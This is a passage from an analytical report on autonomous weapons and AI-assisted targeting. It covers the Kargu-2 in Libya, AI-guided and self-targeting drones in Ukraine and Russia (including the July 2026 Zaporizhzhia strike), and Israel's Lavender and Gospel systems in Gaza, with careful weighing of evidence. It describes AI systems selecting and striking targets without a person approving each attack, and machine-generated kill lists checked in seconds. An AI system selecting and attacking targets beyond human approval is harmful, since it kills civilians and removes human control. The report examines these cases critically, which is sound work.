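Security analyst Zak Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". A soldier in a retreating convoy who saw a quadcopter dive at the truck in front of him could not tell whether an operator three kilometres away had selected the truck on her screen, or whether the software had matched the camera image to its stored model of a truck with nobody watching. The dive and the wreckage would look the same in both cases. The only difference would be in what happened on the operator's screen and in the drone's software before the dive.

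An investigator would therefore need evidence from the attacker's side:

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments with a serial number | That a Kargu-2 struck or crashed there | Who or what selected the target |
| Software from an unexploded munition | Whether it could select targets by itself | Whether the crew used that function |
| Mission log from the munition or its ground control unit | The mode, the target settings and any command to attack | Whether anyone had altered the log |
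| Recording of radio traffic | Whether the operator had a link during the dive | Whether the operator had marked the target earlier |
| Testimony from the crew | What they saw, chose and ordered | Whether they were truthful and understood the software |
| Testimony from survivors | The time, the place and the victims | The mode |

The drone's complete log, ideally backed by a crew member's account, would be the best evidence of whether its software chose the target. But the crew, their commanders and perhaps the manufacturer are the most likely to have the log, and none of them has much reason to release it. A copy on board might not survive the explosion. Radio recordings would be hard to interpret, because the Panel reports that a Turkish electronic warfare system was jamming Haftar's drones at the time. A missing signal would not prove that the software had chosen the target, since an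 operator could have chosen it before losing contact.

It would be difficult even to show that a Kargu-2 had caused a particular death, because long-range missiles and howitzers were also in use, as Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, pointed out. He accepted that the drone could be used autonomously, but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". Kallenborn thought the same report heavily implied that machine learning had played a part in the attack. McDonald's reading is safer, because the Panel's account of the fighting does not mention machine learning, and the evidence that the drone has it comes from STM's advertising.

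The Panel had difficulty finding out more because the pandemic restricted its travel and some states, including Turkey, either did not answer its enquiries about arms supplies or answered without detail. No state or international body appears to have published an investigation into how the Kargu-2 selected its targets in Libya.

### From one paragraph to a first killing

The report attracted wide attention only at the end of May 2021, more than two months after its date. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits Kallenborn and the journalist David Hambling with first reporting the incident.

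Many early articles were more careful than their reputation suggests. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said the attack, "if confirmed", would probably be the first known killing by an autonomous weapon based on machine learning. Al-Monitor noted that the Panel had not specified whether anyone was killed. Headlines tended to be bolder. The headline of Trimble's *UN*, in Aviation Week, said Turkish drones had attacked "in autonomous mode", but its first sentence said only that one "may have" done so.

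Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, treated the use of autonomous weapons as established. Its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* said the report had "revealed" their use and quoted the Panel as writing that fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged…by autonomous weapons systems". The omitted words include "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or", so the Panel had named autonomous weapons as only one of two possible attackers.

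By the autumn of 2022 the story had become even more definite. In a report on an arms fair in South Africa, Military Africa wrote that the drone had killed a human target in Libya "without being instructed to do so". The same article said African delegates were captivated by the Kargu, so the story evidently did not deter buyers.

The effect on the UN talks is harder to see. In 2021 The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, reported a "frenetic debate" among Western security officials and said the Libya report was adding urgency to discussions at the UN. Stop Killer Robots linked the case to the slow pace of the talks, and the UNIDIR commentary cited it as a reason for states to settle their disputes over definitions. But the extracts Rešlová reprints from the ICRC's 3 August statement to the expert group do not mention Libya. They describe autonomous weapons as "highly constrained in their use",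 mostly against military objects, away from civilians and under close human supervision. An unsupervised drone chasing soldiers along a road would have been a striking exception, and relevant to the ban the ICRC was already seeking on weapons that target people. The Review Conference that December ended without a mandate to negotiate.

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thought the argument over a first death was misguided. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he argued that it mattered more whether the drone could be used lawfully. Commanders could largely avoid having to recognise civilians by launching it only where they expected none. Wounded or surrendering soldiers in a retreat posed a harder problem, because a camera may not detect an internal injury or show that a man cannot drop his rifle. Nasu argued that using a weapon while knowing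 it could not spare such soldiers might amount to an order to give no quarter, which the law forbids.

He is right that a strike can be unlawful in either mode, since a human operator who ignores a surrender also breaks the law. But the mode matters for the talks in Geneva, where states are trying to decide what a person must do before a weapon attacks. A confirmed autonomous strike would show that an army had already let a weapon attack without a person in that role.

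### What the case can bear as evidence

Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, writes that it remains unclear whether fully autonomous weapons have killed people on the battlefield. She calls the killings in Libya "alleged" and says that states and companies seem unwilling to say whether such cases count as the use of fully autonomous weapons. Less careful accounts persist, such as a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Lethal autonomous weapon*, which attributes to the UN report the claim that a Kargu 2 "hunted down and attacked a human target".

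STM advertises the drone as "Combat Proven" on its product page, *KARGU*, and still says the operator performs the strike. Both claims can be true, but nobody outside the chain of command can check whether the second was true in Libya.

The Panel's report is reasonable evidence that Turkey supplied the Kargu-2 to one side in the war. It is weaker evidence that munitions there were set up to attack without a data link to an operator, because the source of that claim is unknown. It does not support the claim that a Kargu-2 selected and killed a person, so any count of autonomous attacks should list Libya as unconfirmed. The denials do not disprove such an attack, because they depend on the same unpublished records.

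## Ukraine: drones that finish the attack without the operator

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies have fitted attack drones with software that can steer them into a target after the operator loses contact. By 2026 Ukraine was using such drones in large numbers. Drones that also choose the target are rarer, though both sides appear to have tested them. More is publicly known about these weapons than about the Kargu-2 in Libya, because engineers on each side take apart the other side's lost drones, and manufacturers have shown their products to researchers and reporters.

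### Why jamming favours drones that steer themselves

Both armies rely heavily on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies using live video from an onboard camera and usually crashes into the target. The video and steering commands travel by radio, so a jammer can drown them out by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers protect a radius of about 200–300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position, while larger equipment with its own generators disrupts much wider areas. The portable kind cuts the link to the operator just as the drone makes its final approach, so a drone that cannot steer itself from there will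 probably miss.

Pilots lose control for other reasons too. A hill or a building can block the signal as the drone descends. The video may also reach the pilot two to three seconds late, and in that time a truck at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres. Ukraine's own jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded the country's Unmanned Systems Forces at the time.

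Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots succeed only 30 to 50 percent of the time. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team in late 2024 and early 2025, wrote that he finished his deployment "a bit disillusioned" (quoted in Axe, 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*).

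Both armies also countered jamming with fibre-optic cable. From mid-2024 Russian forces used many drones that unwind a cable behind them and send their signals through it, where jammers cannot block them. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that both armies expanded their use of these drones while software for automatic homing was still unreliable. Because the cable is simple and effective, it probably reduced the pressure to automate for a time.

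But a drone on a cable still needs an operator near the front, and armies on both sides hunt operators. Russia formed a unit called Rubicon to find and attack Ukrainian ones. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister and later its defence minister, gave the danger to operators as a reason for more autonomy in an interview reported in RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*. He wanted operators to control drones from any city in the country, and eventually to let the drones work by themselves.

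Ukraine would have reasons to automate even if its radio links could not be jammed, because it is short of soldiers and skilled pilots take a long time to train. CSIS found that a recruit could learn to use a drone's automatic functions in half an hour to a day.

### Navigation, terminal guidance and target selection

Reports on "AI drones" often confuse three functions that have very different consequences for human control. The first is navigating without satellites. The second is terminal guidance, which steers the drone through the last part of its attack, usually after an operator has marked the target. The third is choosing the target.

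When GPS is jammed, drones can navigate by using software to compare camera images of rivers, roads and buildings with maps stored on board. Ukraine's long-range drones use this method to follow routes planned to avoid Russian air defences, usually with more than 1,000 waypoints. One of them, the Lyutyi, has reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It can fly part of a journey of over 1,000 kilometres by itself, but CSIS describes its final approach as mainly manual.

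Terminal guidance automates the last part of a drone's attack. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module for FPV drones, made up of a camera and a small computer, for around $50 to $100. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck on the video and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over. One algorithm tracked the truck in the picture while another flew the drone. A neural network kept correcting the truck's outline.

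The VGI-9, which drone manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used systems, works in much the same way. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. The pilot can still make small corrections after that, for instance towards the thinner armour of a tank, but the drone continues on its own if the radio link fails.

With either system, a person has chosen the truck but may lose the chance to change their mind. If the truck stops beside a group of civilians after the link has failed, nobody can call off the attack. Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race* puts the terminal phase at the last 500 metres, so this period is short, but some systems lock on from further away.

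Software must recognise objects before it can choose a target. ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, sells a module about the size of a bar of soap that detects infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, tanks and other targets, and can lock on from one kilometre. ZIR told CSIS that it was working towards full autonomy and that the drone could receive a mission to find and destroy targets in a specified zone without communications.

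Such modules are clear examples of latent autonomy, because the pilot's switch may be all that keeps the drone from attacking without approval.

*Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists navigation, recognition and engagement as tasks for AI, but states that a human operator makes the final decision on target selection and engagement. The ministry does not explain how a drone enforces this policy.

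### From 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent

The best-known figure for terminal guidance comes from the CSIS report, in which Bondar writes that automatic navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. She based the report on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She writes that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed that the figure was correct, but she cites no trial or mission records for it.

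Agreement among soldiers who use the drones is some evidence for the estimate. But manufacturers benefit from a high number, and people in a small industry may repeat the same estimate to each other. The report also says the strikes are expected to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so a success may mean a damaged tank or a hit on the edge of a trench.

It is also unclear which flights the percentages cover. If they exclude drones that crashed or got lost before the pilot could lock on, the improvement would be smaller for an army counting every drone it launches. The ranges also fit poorly with the report's summary that strikes became "three to four times" more likely to succeed. That is true of a rise from 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent, but a rise from 10 percent to the same range would be at least sevenfold.

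CSIS adds that attackers now often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The percentages imply roughly the same numbers, so this may be the same estimate restated. Forces News similarly claims that AI can make a novice pilot four times as effective, but attributes this only to "data".

Another manufacturer, however, said in May 2025 that after almost two years of testing the technology was still "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used at the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War. He said pilots struggled to get quadcopters close enough to lock on, the drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. CSIS, by contrast, had given an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat.

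Both accounts may be accurate for different drones. The same manufacturer said terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, and a better camera makes a large difference. A fair test would have the same crews attack similar targets on the same stretch of front, with and without the module, and count every launch. It is reasonable to believe that terminal guidance helps considerably against jamming, but the size of the gain will remain uncertain until someone publishes such a test.

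### How widely Ukraine uses it

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither the Ukrainian nor the Russian army was yet using AI drones at scale and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature.

That judgement was reasonable at the time but is now out of date, at least for terminal guidance. Axe, a journalist who covers the war, dates the first large-scale use of AI targeting on short-range FPV drones to 2025. Longer-range drones followed in the spring of 2026, when they began to hit Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the contested zone at the front. Axe thinks AI has largely solved the jamming problem that had disillusioned Jajcay.

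In September 2026 the defence ministry counted more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision that Ukrainian units were using to strike targets. More than 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI-enabled drones, and the ministry aimed to put the technology on every drone at the front. The ministry's count is of products, so it does not show how many drones carry them. The 46 "AI solutions" listed on the government's online marketplace include optical stabilisation as well as target recognition and terminal guidance, so a drone with AI does not necessarily choose its own target.

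Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, or about 110 a day, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, a report for the defence publisher Janes. Most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 km. Its maker, Perennial Autonomy, is an American company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

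Both claims come from one unnamed defence source, who spoke to Janes on 2 September. The number refers to munitions Ukraine deployed, so it does not show how many hit a target. "Most" could mean 55 percent or 95 percent, and "guidance and targeting" could range from homing on a truck that an operator has marked to choosing the truck. Janes places the targets inside Russia, whereas earlier accounts of the Hornet mainly describe attacks on supply routes to occupied southern Ukraine, including Crimea.

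On the same day, the Russian state news agency Tass quoted a source in the Russian security services as saying that most of the Ukrainian drones reaching Russia flew pre-programmed routes by themselves, while operators still controlled some of those sent against high-value targets. Rozouvan presents this as Russian confirmation that Ukraine uses autonomously guided drones. The statement supports the claim about navigation, but a drone can follow a programmed route without choosing its own target.

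### A strike with a Hornet or a Bumblebee

The fullest public account of a single strike is *The New York Times*' description of an attack by a Bumblebee, a quadcopter that Schmidt's company also makes. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* retells it in Vietnamese, and Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul* does so in Romanian.

A Ukrainian surveillance drone had spotted signs of a Russian drone crew moving into abandoned warehouses near Borysivka, a village by the Russian border. Jamming stopped two attacks with ordinary FPV drones. A pilot called Lipa then flew a Bumblebee over the village, and his navigator, Bober, compared the camera's view of a warehouse with a digital map and confirmed the target. Lipa locked on to the warehouse and flipped a switch. The Bumblebee dived and lost contact with the two men as it neared the ground, but it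 kept the building in view, corrected its course and exploded against the outer wall. Another drone filmed the strike, but nobody could tell whether any Russian soldier was hurt.

People made all the important choices here. They interpreted the surveillance video and ordered the attack, and Bober and Lipa picked the building. The software only had to keep hitting the same warehouse, which was a stationary target. According to the manufacturer, Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025.

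A Hornet strike is harder to reconstruct, because the munition flies much further and often attacks moving vehicles. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards "a rough target area over 100 miles away". AI then directs them onto Russian military targets "as they find them", according to *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). Brown said the software had learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

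The table goes step by step through an illustrative attack on a military truck on a supply road. It combines Brown's description with the reports from Janes and the defence ministry, and is not a record of a particular strike.

| Stage | What happens | Where a person decides | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Planners pick a stretch of road that Russian convoys use | They choose the area, the time and probably the kinds of target | The size of the area, and what the software accepts as a target |
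| Flight | The Hornet flies to the area | The crew sets the destination and presumably the route | Whether an operator usually has a video link on the way |
| Search | Software looks for objects that match its training | Possibly nobody | How often it takes a civilian lorry for a military one |
| Selection | One truck becomes the target | An operator, according to the ministry; Brown does not mention one | Whether an operator approves each truck |
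| Dive | Software tracks the truck and steers into it | Nobody has to | Whether an operator can still abort |
| Assessment | Analysts study any available footage | They judge what the Hornet hit | The share of hits, misses and civilian casualties |

If the Hornet selects and attacks a truck without an operator looking at a picture of the target and approving the attack, it is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, even though people chose the road. With that approval, it is a long-range version of the Bumblebee.

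The ministry's assurance and Brown's description could both be true. The ministry may count choosing the road and the kind of vehicle as the operator's "final decision", or operators may approve targets when they have a link and let the software choose otherwise. Approving every target in a launch of hundreds would require enough people to watch the screens and a link to each munition that works more than 100 miles away despite Russian jamming. At least some Hornets have therefore probably selected vehicles without an operator approving the specific target. But Brown was describing what the system can do, and no published record of a strike shows a Hornet doing this.

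### Lancet, Tyuvik and the Russian drones said to choose targets

Russia began using machine vision on the Lancet-3, a loitering munition, in mid to late 2023. Machine vision lets a munition store an image of a target and stay locked on it, even if the target moves. The early versions had faults. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Western experts doubted that the munition could reliably recognise objects. Fedorov nevertheless said a month later that Ukraine would soon have its own equivalent.

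In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with a homing system. They said an operator chooses the target and the drone then strikes it autonomously, without satellite navigation or a link to the pilot. This combines terminal guidance with satellite-free navigation, much like the Ukrainian systems.

Another drone, used by Russia, reportedly detects, classifies and selects targets by itself and does not need an operator to authorise the strike. The Institute for the Study of War lists a three-kilogram warhead, a range of up to 80 kilometres and a Jetson module, a small computer made by the American chip company Nvidia. On 18 May 2025 a Ukrainian expert on electronic warfare observed six of the drones flying together, with wings in different colours so that they could recognise one another. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50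 a day, in test groups of two to six.

At that rate, Russia would have sent out around a thousand autonomous weapons a month, more than a year before the case that made headlines in August 2026. This is odd in a report whose title says the revolution has not arrived. However, the institute qualifies almost every detail with "reportedly" and describes no strike in which the software chose what to hit.

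According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukraine's military intelligence service has described a Russian drone, the V2U, in similar terms. It too has a Jetson computer, navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, and reportedly selects targets autonomously. The two may well be the same drone. Ukrainian air defence intercepted another model with a Jetson, the MS001, in the Sumy region. These parts are strong evidence that the drones can process images on board, but drones need that ability for terminal guidance as well as for target selection.

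### Developers who say full autonomy has not arrived

In 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on more than a dozen interviews with developers, drone makers, military insiders and analysts. It concluded that no weapon yet performed every step, from navigation to detecting, selecting and striking targets, without a human pilot. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said the automatic decision-making component was still missing. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Jack", said autonomy existed only in single tasks, such as tracking and terminal guidance.

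Another National Guard developer, "Walrus", disagreed in the same article. He said both sides already had the capability but did not yet use it widely, and he expected more use within 18 months. They disagreed partly because Jack was talking about systems that work reliably at scale, while Walrus meant that the capability existed.

Reliability is a serious obstacle. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed tanks that human pilots could see. A target that takes up only a few pixels is hard to recognise, and a good thermal camera is expensive for an aircraft that will fly only once. Software trained on summer footage can make mistakes in snow. Russia has painted its parked aircraft and put tyres on them so that they look less like the images stored in a drone.

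Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, said its model identified Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. That appears to be the model's own confidence in its answer, shown as a number above each vehicle, which is not the same as being right 80 percent of the time. The defence ministry gives more informative figures for its Avengers software, which finds 70 percent of the enemy equipment visible in drone video and takes 2.2 seconds for each item.

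Neither figure measures how often a program mistakes something like a farmer's tractor for a tank, and the ministry gives no rate for such mistakes. They matter most to civilians because they may kill the farmer, while missing three tanks in ten wastes some drones. An army with few pilots and plenty of cheap drones could accept that miss rate, so the developers' doubts are better evidence of how well autonomous weapons work than of whether anyone uses them.

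### The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

On 6 July 2026, small Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. One crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Seven weeks later, Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, in *The New York Times*, that software had guided the drone without a pilot. According to Ukrainian officers and drone experts, people had programmed it to fly to that petrol station. Once there, it chose the exact object to hit by itself, most likely propane tanks.

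Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside. The computer in the drone that struck was not encrypted, so they could read its terrain images and code. They said the code showed the kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

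These findings do not all support the same conclusion. No operator could have steered the drone without an antenna, but a drone flying to stored coordinates does not need one either. The terrain images show how the drone found its way. Only the code bears on whether it selected a target, and the public has only the officials' description of that code. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, but the photographs were of two other drones recovered in the city. The wreckage of the drone that killed Bubynets does not appear in the article.

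The drone also hit a wall instead of a propane tank. It may have recognised the tanks and failed to reach them, or it may never have selected a target.

Despite these gaps, the evidence is considerably stronger than in the Libyan case, because investigators say they have read the drone's software. But the investigators are Ukrainian officials, and Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians. An independent laboratory could check their account if Ukraine handed over the module. For now, there is good reason to believe that Russia is testing drones that select objects within an area chosen by people, but weaker reason to believe that this drone had selected an object when it crashed.

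Some headlines went further than their sources. Bondar, who had written in the 2025 CSIS report that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, told Kramer this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported this as the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. Soldiers may have died earlier in attacks by the drones that Ukrainian experts described in 2025, but nobody has established whether any did.

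The human choice of targets was also a problem. Local air defence officers say Russia had been testing these drones on pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and on military recruitment centres, all of which people had selected. But Bubynets was running away when the drone came down. A pilot watching over a video link could have seen her and turned the drone aside, but this drone had no such link.

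Ukraine has tested similar weapons. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* reports Fedorov's statement that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its targets without a radio link to a pilot. He said it had been used in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but was not in mass production. According to Meduza, there are no reports of deaths from those strikes. Fedorov was speaking about his own country's programme and gained nothing obvious by admitting to it, so his statement is some of the best evidence that anyone has used a self-targeting drone in the war.

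*The Wall Street Journal* had earlier described another step, in which three Ukrainian drones flew to a Russian position at night and decided among themselves when to strike, according to Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*. The account does not describe the drones choosing the position, which would have been a larger decision.

### Ukraine's position on a treaty

Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS found that Ukraine's armed forces use "autonomous" for almost any unmanned system, and that the country plans to align its rules with international law, which is unsettled on the subject. Ukraine's military wants machines to replace soldiers in direct combat, and people eventually to decide only whether to attack.

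As defence minister, Fedorov wanted to go further. "The world needs security, and only autonomous weapons can ensure it," he said in an interview that Caspian Post reposted as *Enter the Killer Robots*. The news site razomua.media also quotes him calling autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and saying that the countries that possess them will be protected.

Fedorov's remarks do not show whether Ukraine would accept a binding treaty. He was arguing for having the weapons, and a government can want a weapon while accepting rules on its use, as the nuclear comparison shows. He also no longer speaks for the government, because President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed him on 16 July 2026 in a dispute over how to fight the war. PBS's *Ukraine fights under an interim defense chief after Zelenskyy's contested government shake-up* (2026) describes the dispute as a split between the military's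 old guard and its young innovators.

The defence ministry says an operator makes the final decision, which is closer to what supporters of a treaty want. If that is accurate, Ukraine could accept a rule requiring a person to approve each target and still keep most of the drones it now relies on. The drone it tested in Crimea would break that rule. Ukraine has too few soldiers and Russia is testing the same kind of weapon, so Ukraine has little incentive to give that drone up unless Russia is bound as well.

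## Gaza and Iran: software that proposes targets

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people who then order the attack. Israel used several in the war in Gaza that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, and reports of the US and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026 also described AI-assisted targeting. The dispute in Gaza is over how carefully officers checked the software's suggestions before a bombing, whereas in Ukraine it is over what a drone's software does after launch.

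### Where the software stops

An autonomous weapon needs no further human action once a person has activated it, whereas a decision-support system only produces a name or a set of coordinates for people to act on. If a program marks a man in Gaza City as a probable militant, an officer still has to accept the name, a commander has to order a strike, and a pilot has to fly to the man's house, and any of them can refuse.

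Software that proposes targets may still make a harder judgement than a drone that homes in on a truck. The drone only has to recognise a truck, and an operator with a video link can see whether it has picked a bus by mistake. A program that infers from phone records that someone belongs to an armed group can make a mistake that nobody will notice by looking at his house.

Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed four digital tools that Israel's military used in Gaza. One tracked mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of the north. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, listed buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rated people by their suspected links to armed groups, and "Where's Daddy?" was meant to determine when a target was in a particular place.

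### Lavender and the Gospel

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. It is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting.

They said Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Engineers trained it on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program learned which characteristics those people shared and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target.

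*Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation of the same programs, cites people familiar with Lavender who said that indirect clues could raise a person's score, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing address or phone number. Many civilians also move house and change phones during a war.

A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak. The number depended on the score required to mark someone. On days with too few targets, B. said, officers attacked people with lower scores, and a broader definition of "Hamas operative" added police and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the data scientists said the training data also included such people, which made the system more likely to mark civilians whose phone habits resembled theirs.

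According to the Washington Post, the Gospel software used hundreds of predictive algorithms to search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks for the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. One algorithm looked through thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rocket launchers. A former military leader said the tools could do a week's work in 30 minutes.

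The best-known figure for its output comes from Aviv Kochavi, the military's chief of staff until early 2023. He said in an interview that Israel had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an earlier investigation from November 2023, quoted the interview. Kochavi was boasting about a programme he had promoted, and the figure does not show how many of the targets were correct.

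The Gospel's 2021 output also cannot account for the scale of the bombing in 2023. The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. At its 2021 rate, the Gospel would have supplied 3,500 of them. Its output may have risen by then, but the military had other sources, including a "target bank" that analysts had compiled by hand before the war. Kingsley (2024) reported in the New York Times article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* that the air force went through much of that list within days, which left intelligence officers under intense pressure to find more targets.

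### What the military says

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the central claims. They told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and that the military used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". In a longer statement, the IDF (2024) said that a trained analyst must identify every target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. They also said that neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

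The military's account and the investigations differ at almost every stage of an attack on a suspected junior militant.

| Stage | What the investigations report | What the IDF describes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a name | Lavender scores people, and officers set a threshold | A database organises intelligence that analysts already have |
| Checking it | Checks ranged from a few seconds to five hours, and some units made none | An analyst examines each target independently, and an officer approves it |
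| Finding the person | Tracking software alerts an officer when the target seems to be at home | The 2024 statement does not mention "Where's Daddy?" |
| Estimating civilian harm | Officers often used a rough model of local phone use and a fixed limit on deaths | Officers assess each strike individually |
| Ordering the strike | Mid-ranking officers had broad authority | A commander decides, with legal and operational advice |

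Some of the military's earlier remarks appear to conflict with its denials. In 2023 the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described one of its systems in a lecture at Tel Aviv University, and +972 Magazine obtained the footage and slides. He said the system found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, which amounts to predicting whether a person is a militant, and that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold. In November 2023 the military also said the Gospel allowed it to "produce targets at a fast pace", but in its 2024 statement it said the tools cannot generate targets on their own.

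The same lecture supports the military on another point. The officer said that people "of flesh and blood" made the decisions in the end.

The New York Times' account of Lavender is also closer to the military's than +972's is. Citing 16 soldiers and officials, the newspaper describes Lavender as one of several databases that listed the phone numbers and addresses of suspected militants. Three sources told The Washington Post that Lavender gave people scores. These descriptions are compatible, since a database can hold a score for each person. It is unclear how many of the officers who used Lavender knew how names got into it.

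The three investigations relied mainly on unnamed sources, partly because Israeli soldiers can be prosecuted for describing military technology without permission. Some of the same people may have spoken to more than one newsroom. +972 shared its accounts with The Guardian, according to Fortune (2024), so the Guardian's coverage is not separate confirmation. The New York Times and The Washington Post did their own interviews, the Times with more than 100 soldiers and officials, and both found that some soldiers had treated Lavender's output as sufficient. An essay in the London Review of Books also cites its author's own sources for the wide use of Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?". Israel's wide use of the tools is therefore well established, but how most officers checked the results is less certain.

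### Twenty seconds a name

The 20-second figure comes from B., who told +972 that he spent that long on each target at that stage and did "dozens of them every day". He checked only that the person was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed groups were assumed to have no women in their ranks. Several other sources described the same check. It could show that a militant's wife had his phone, but not that his brother or son had it. B. said that mistakes involving these male relatives happened often.

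If officers had spent 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names, the whole list would have taken about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days for one person. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked in the military's target centre early in the war. If they had divided the list equally, each would have needed about 41 minutes.

The Post's sources gave a much wider range for vetting suggestions from Lavender and the Gospel, from three minutes to five hours each. Vetting 37,000 names would take 1,850 hours at three minutes each and 185,000 hours at five hours each. The longer total would take 300 analysts 51 days of 12-hour shifts.

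These totals are illustrations, because nobody has published how many names officers reviewed. The 37,000 were people marked as possible targets, not people bombed. The 20 seconds covered only the check on the person's identity, and B. said the likely civilian harm was examined afterwards.

The short check reflected a decision about how much a junior target was worth, as well as a shortage of staff. An intelligence source told +972 that in war there is no time to investigate every junior target, but the calculation weakens that defence. With an hour for each name, the same 300 analysts could have gone through the entire list in a little over ten days, though this may be optimistic because they had other work and the list kept changing. Even so, the military could have checked fewer people more carefully. At 20 seconds each, even 100 names a day would have taken one officer little more than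 half an hour.

### The 10 percent error rate

According to +972's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand about two weeks into the war. They found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas, and the military then approved the lists for general use. If the 10 percent error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

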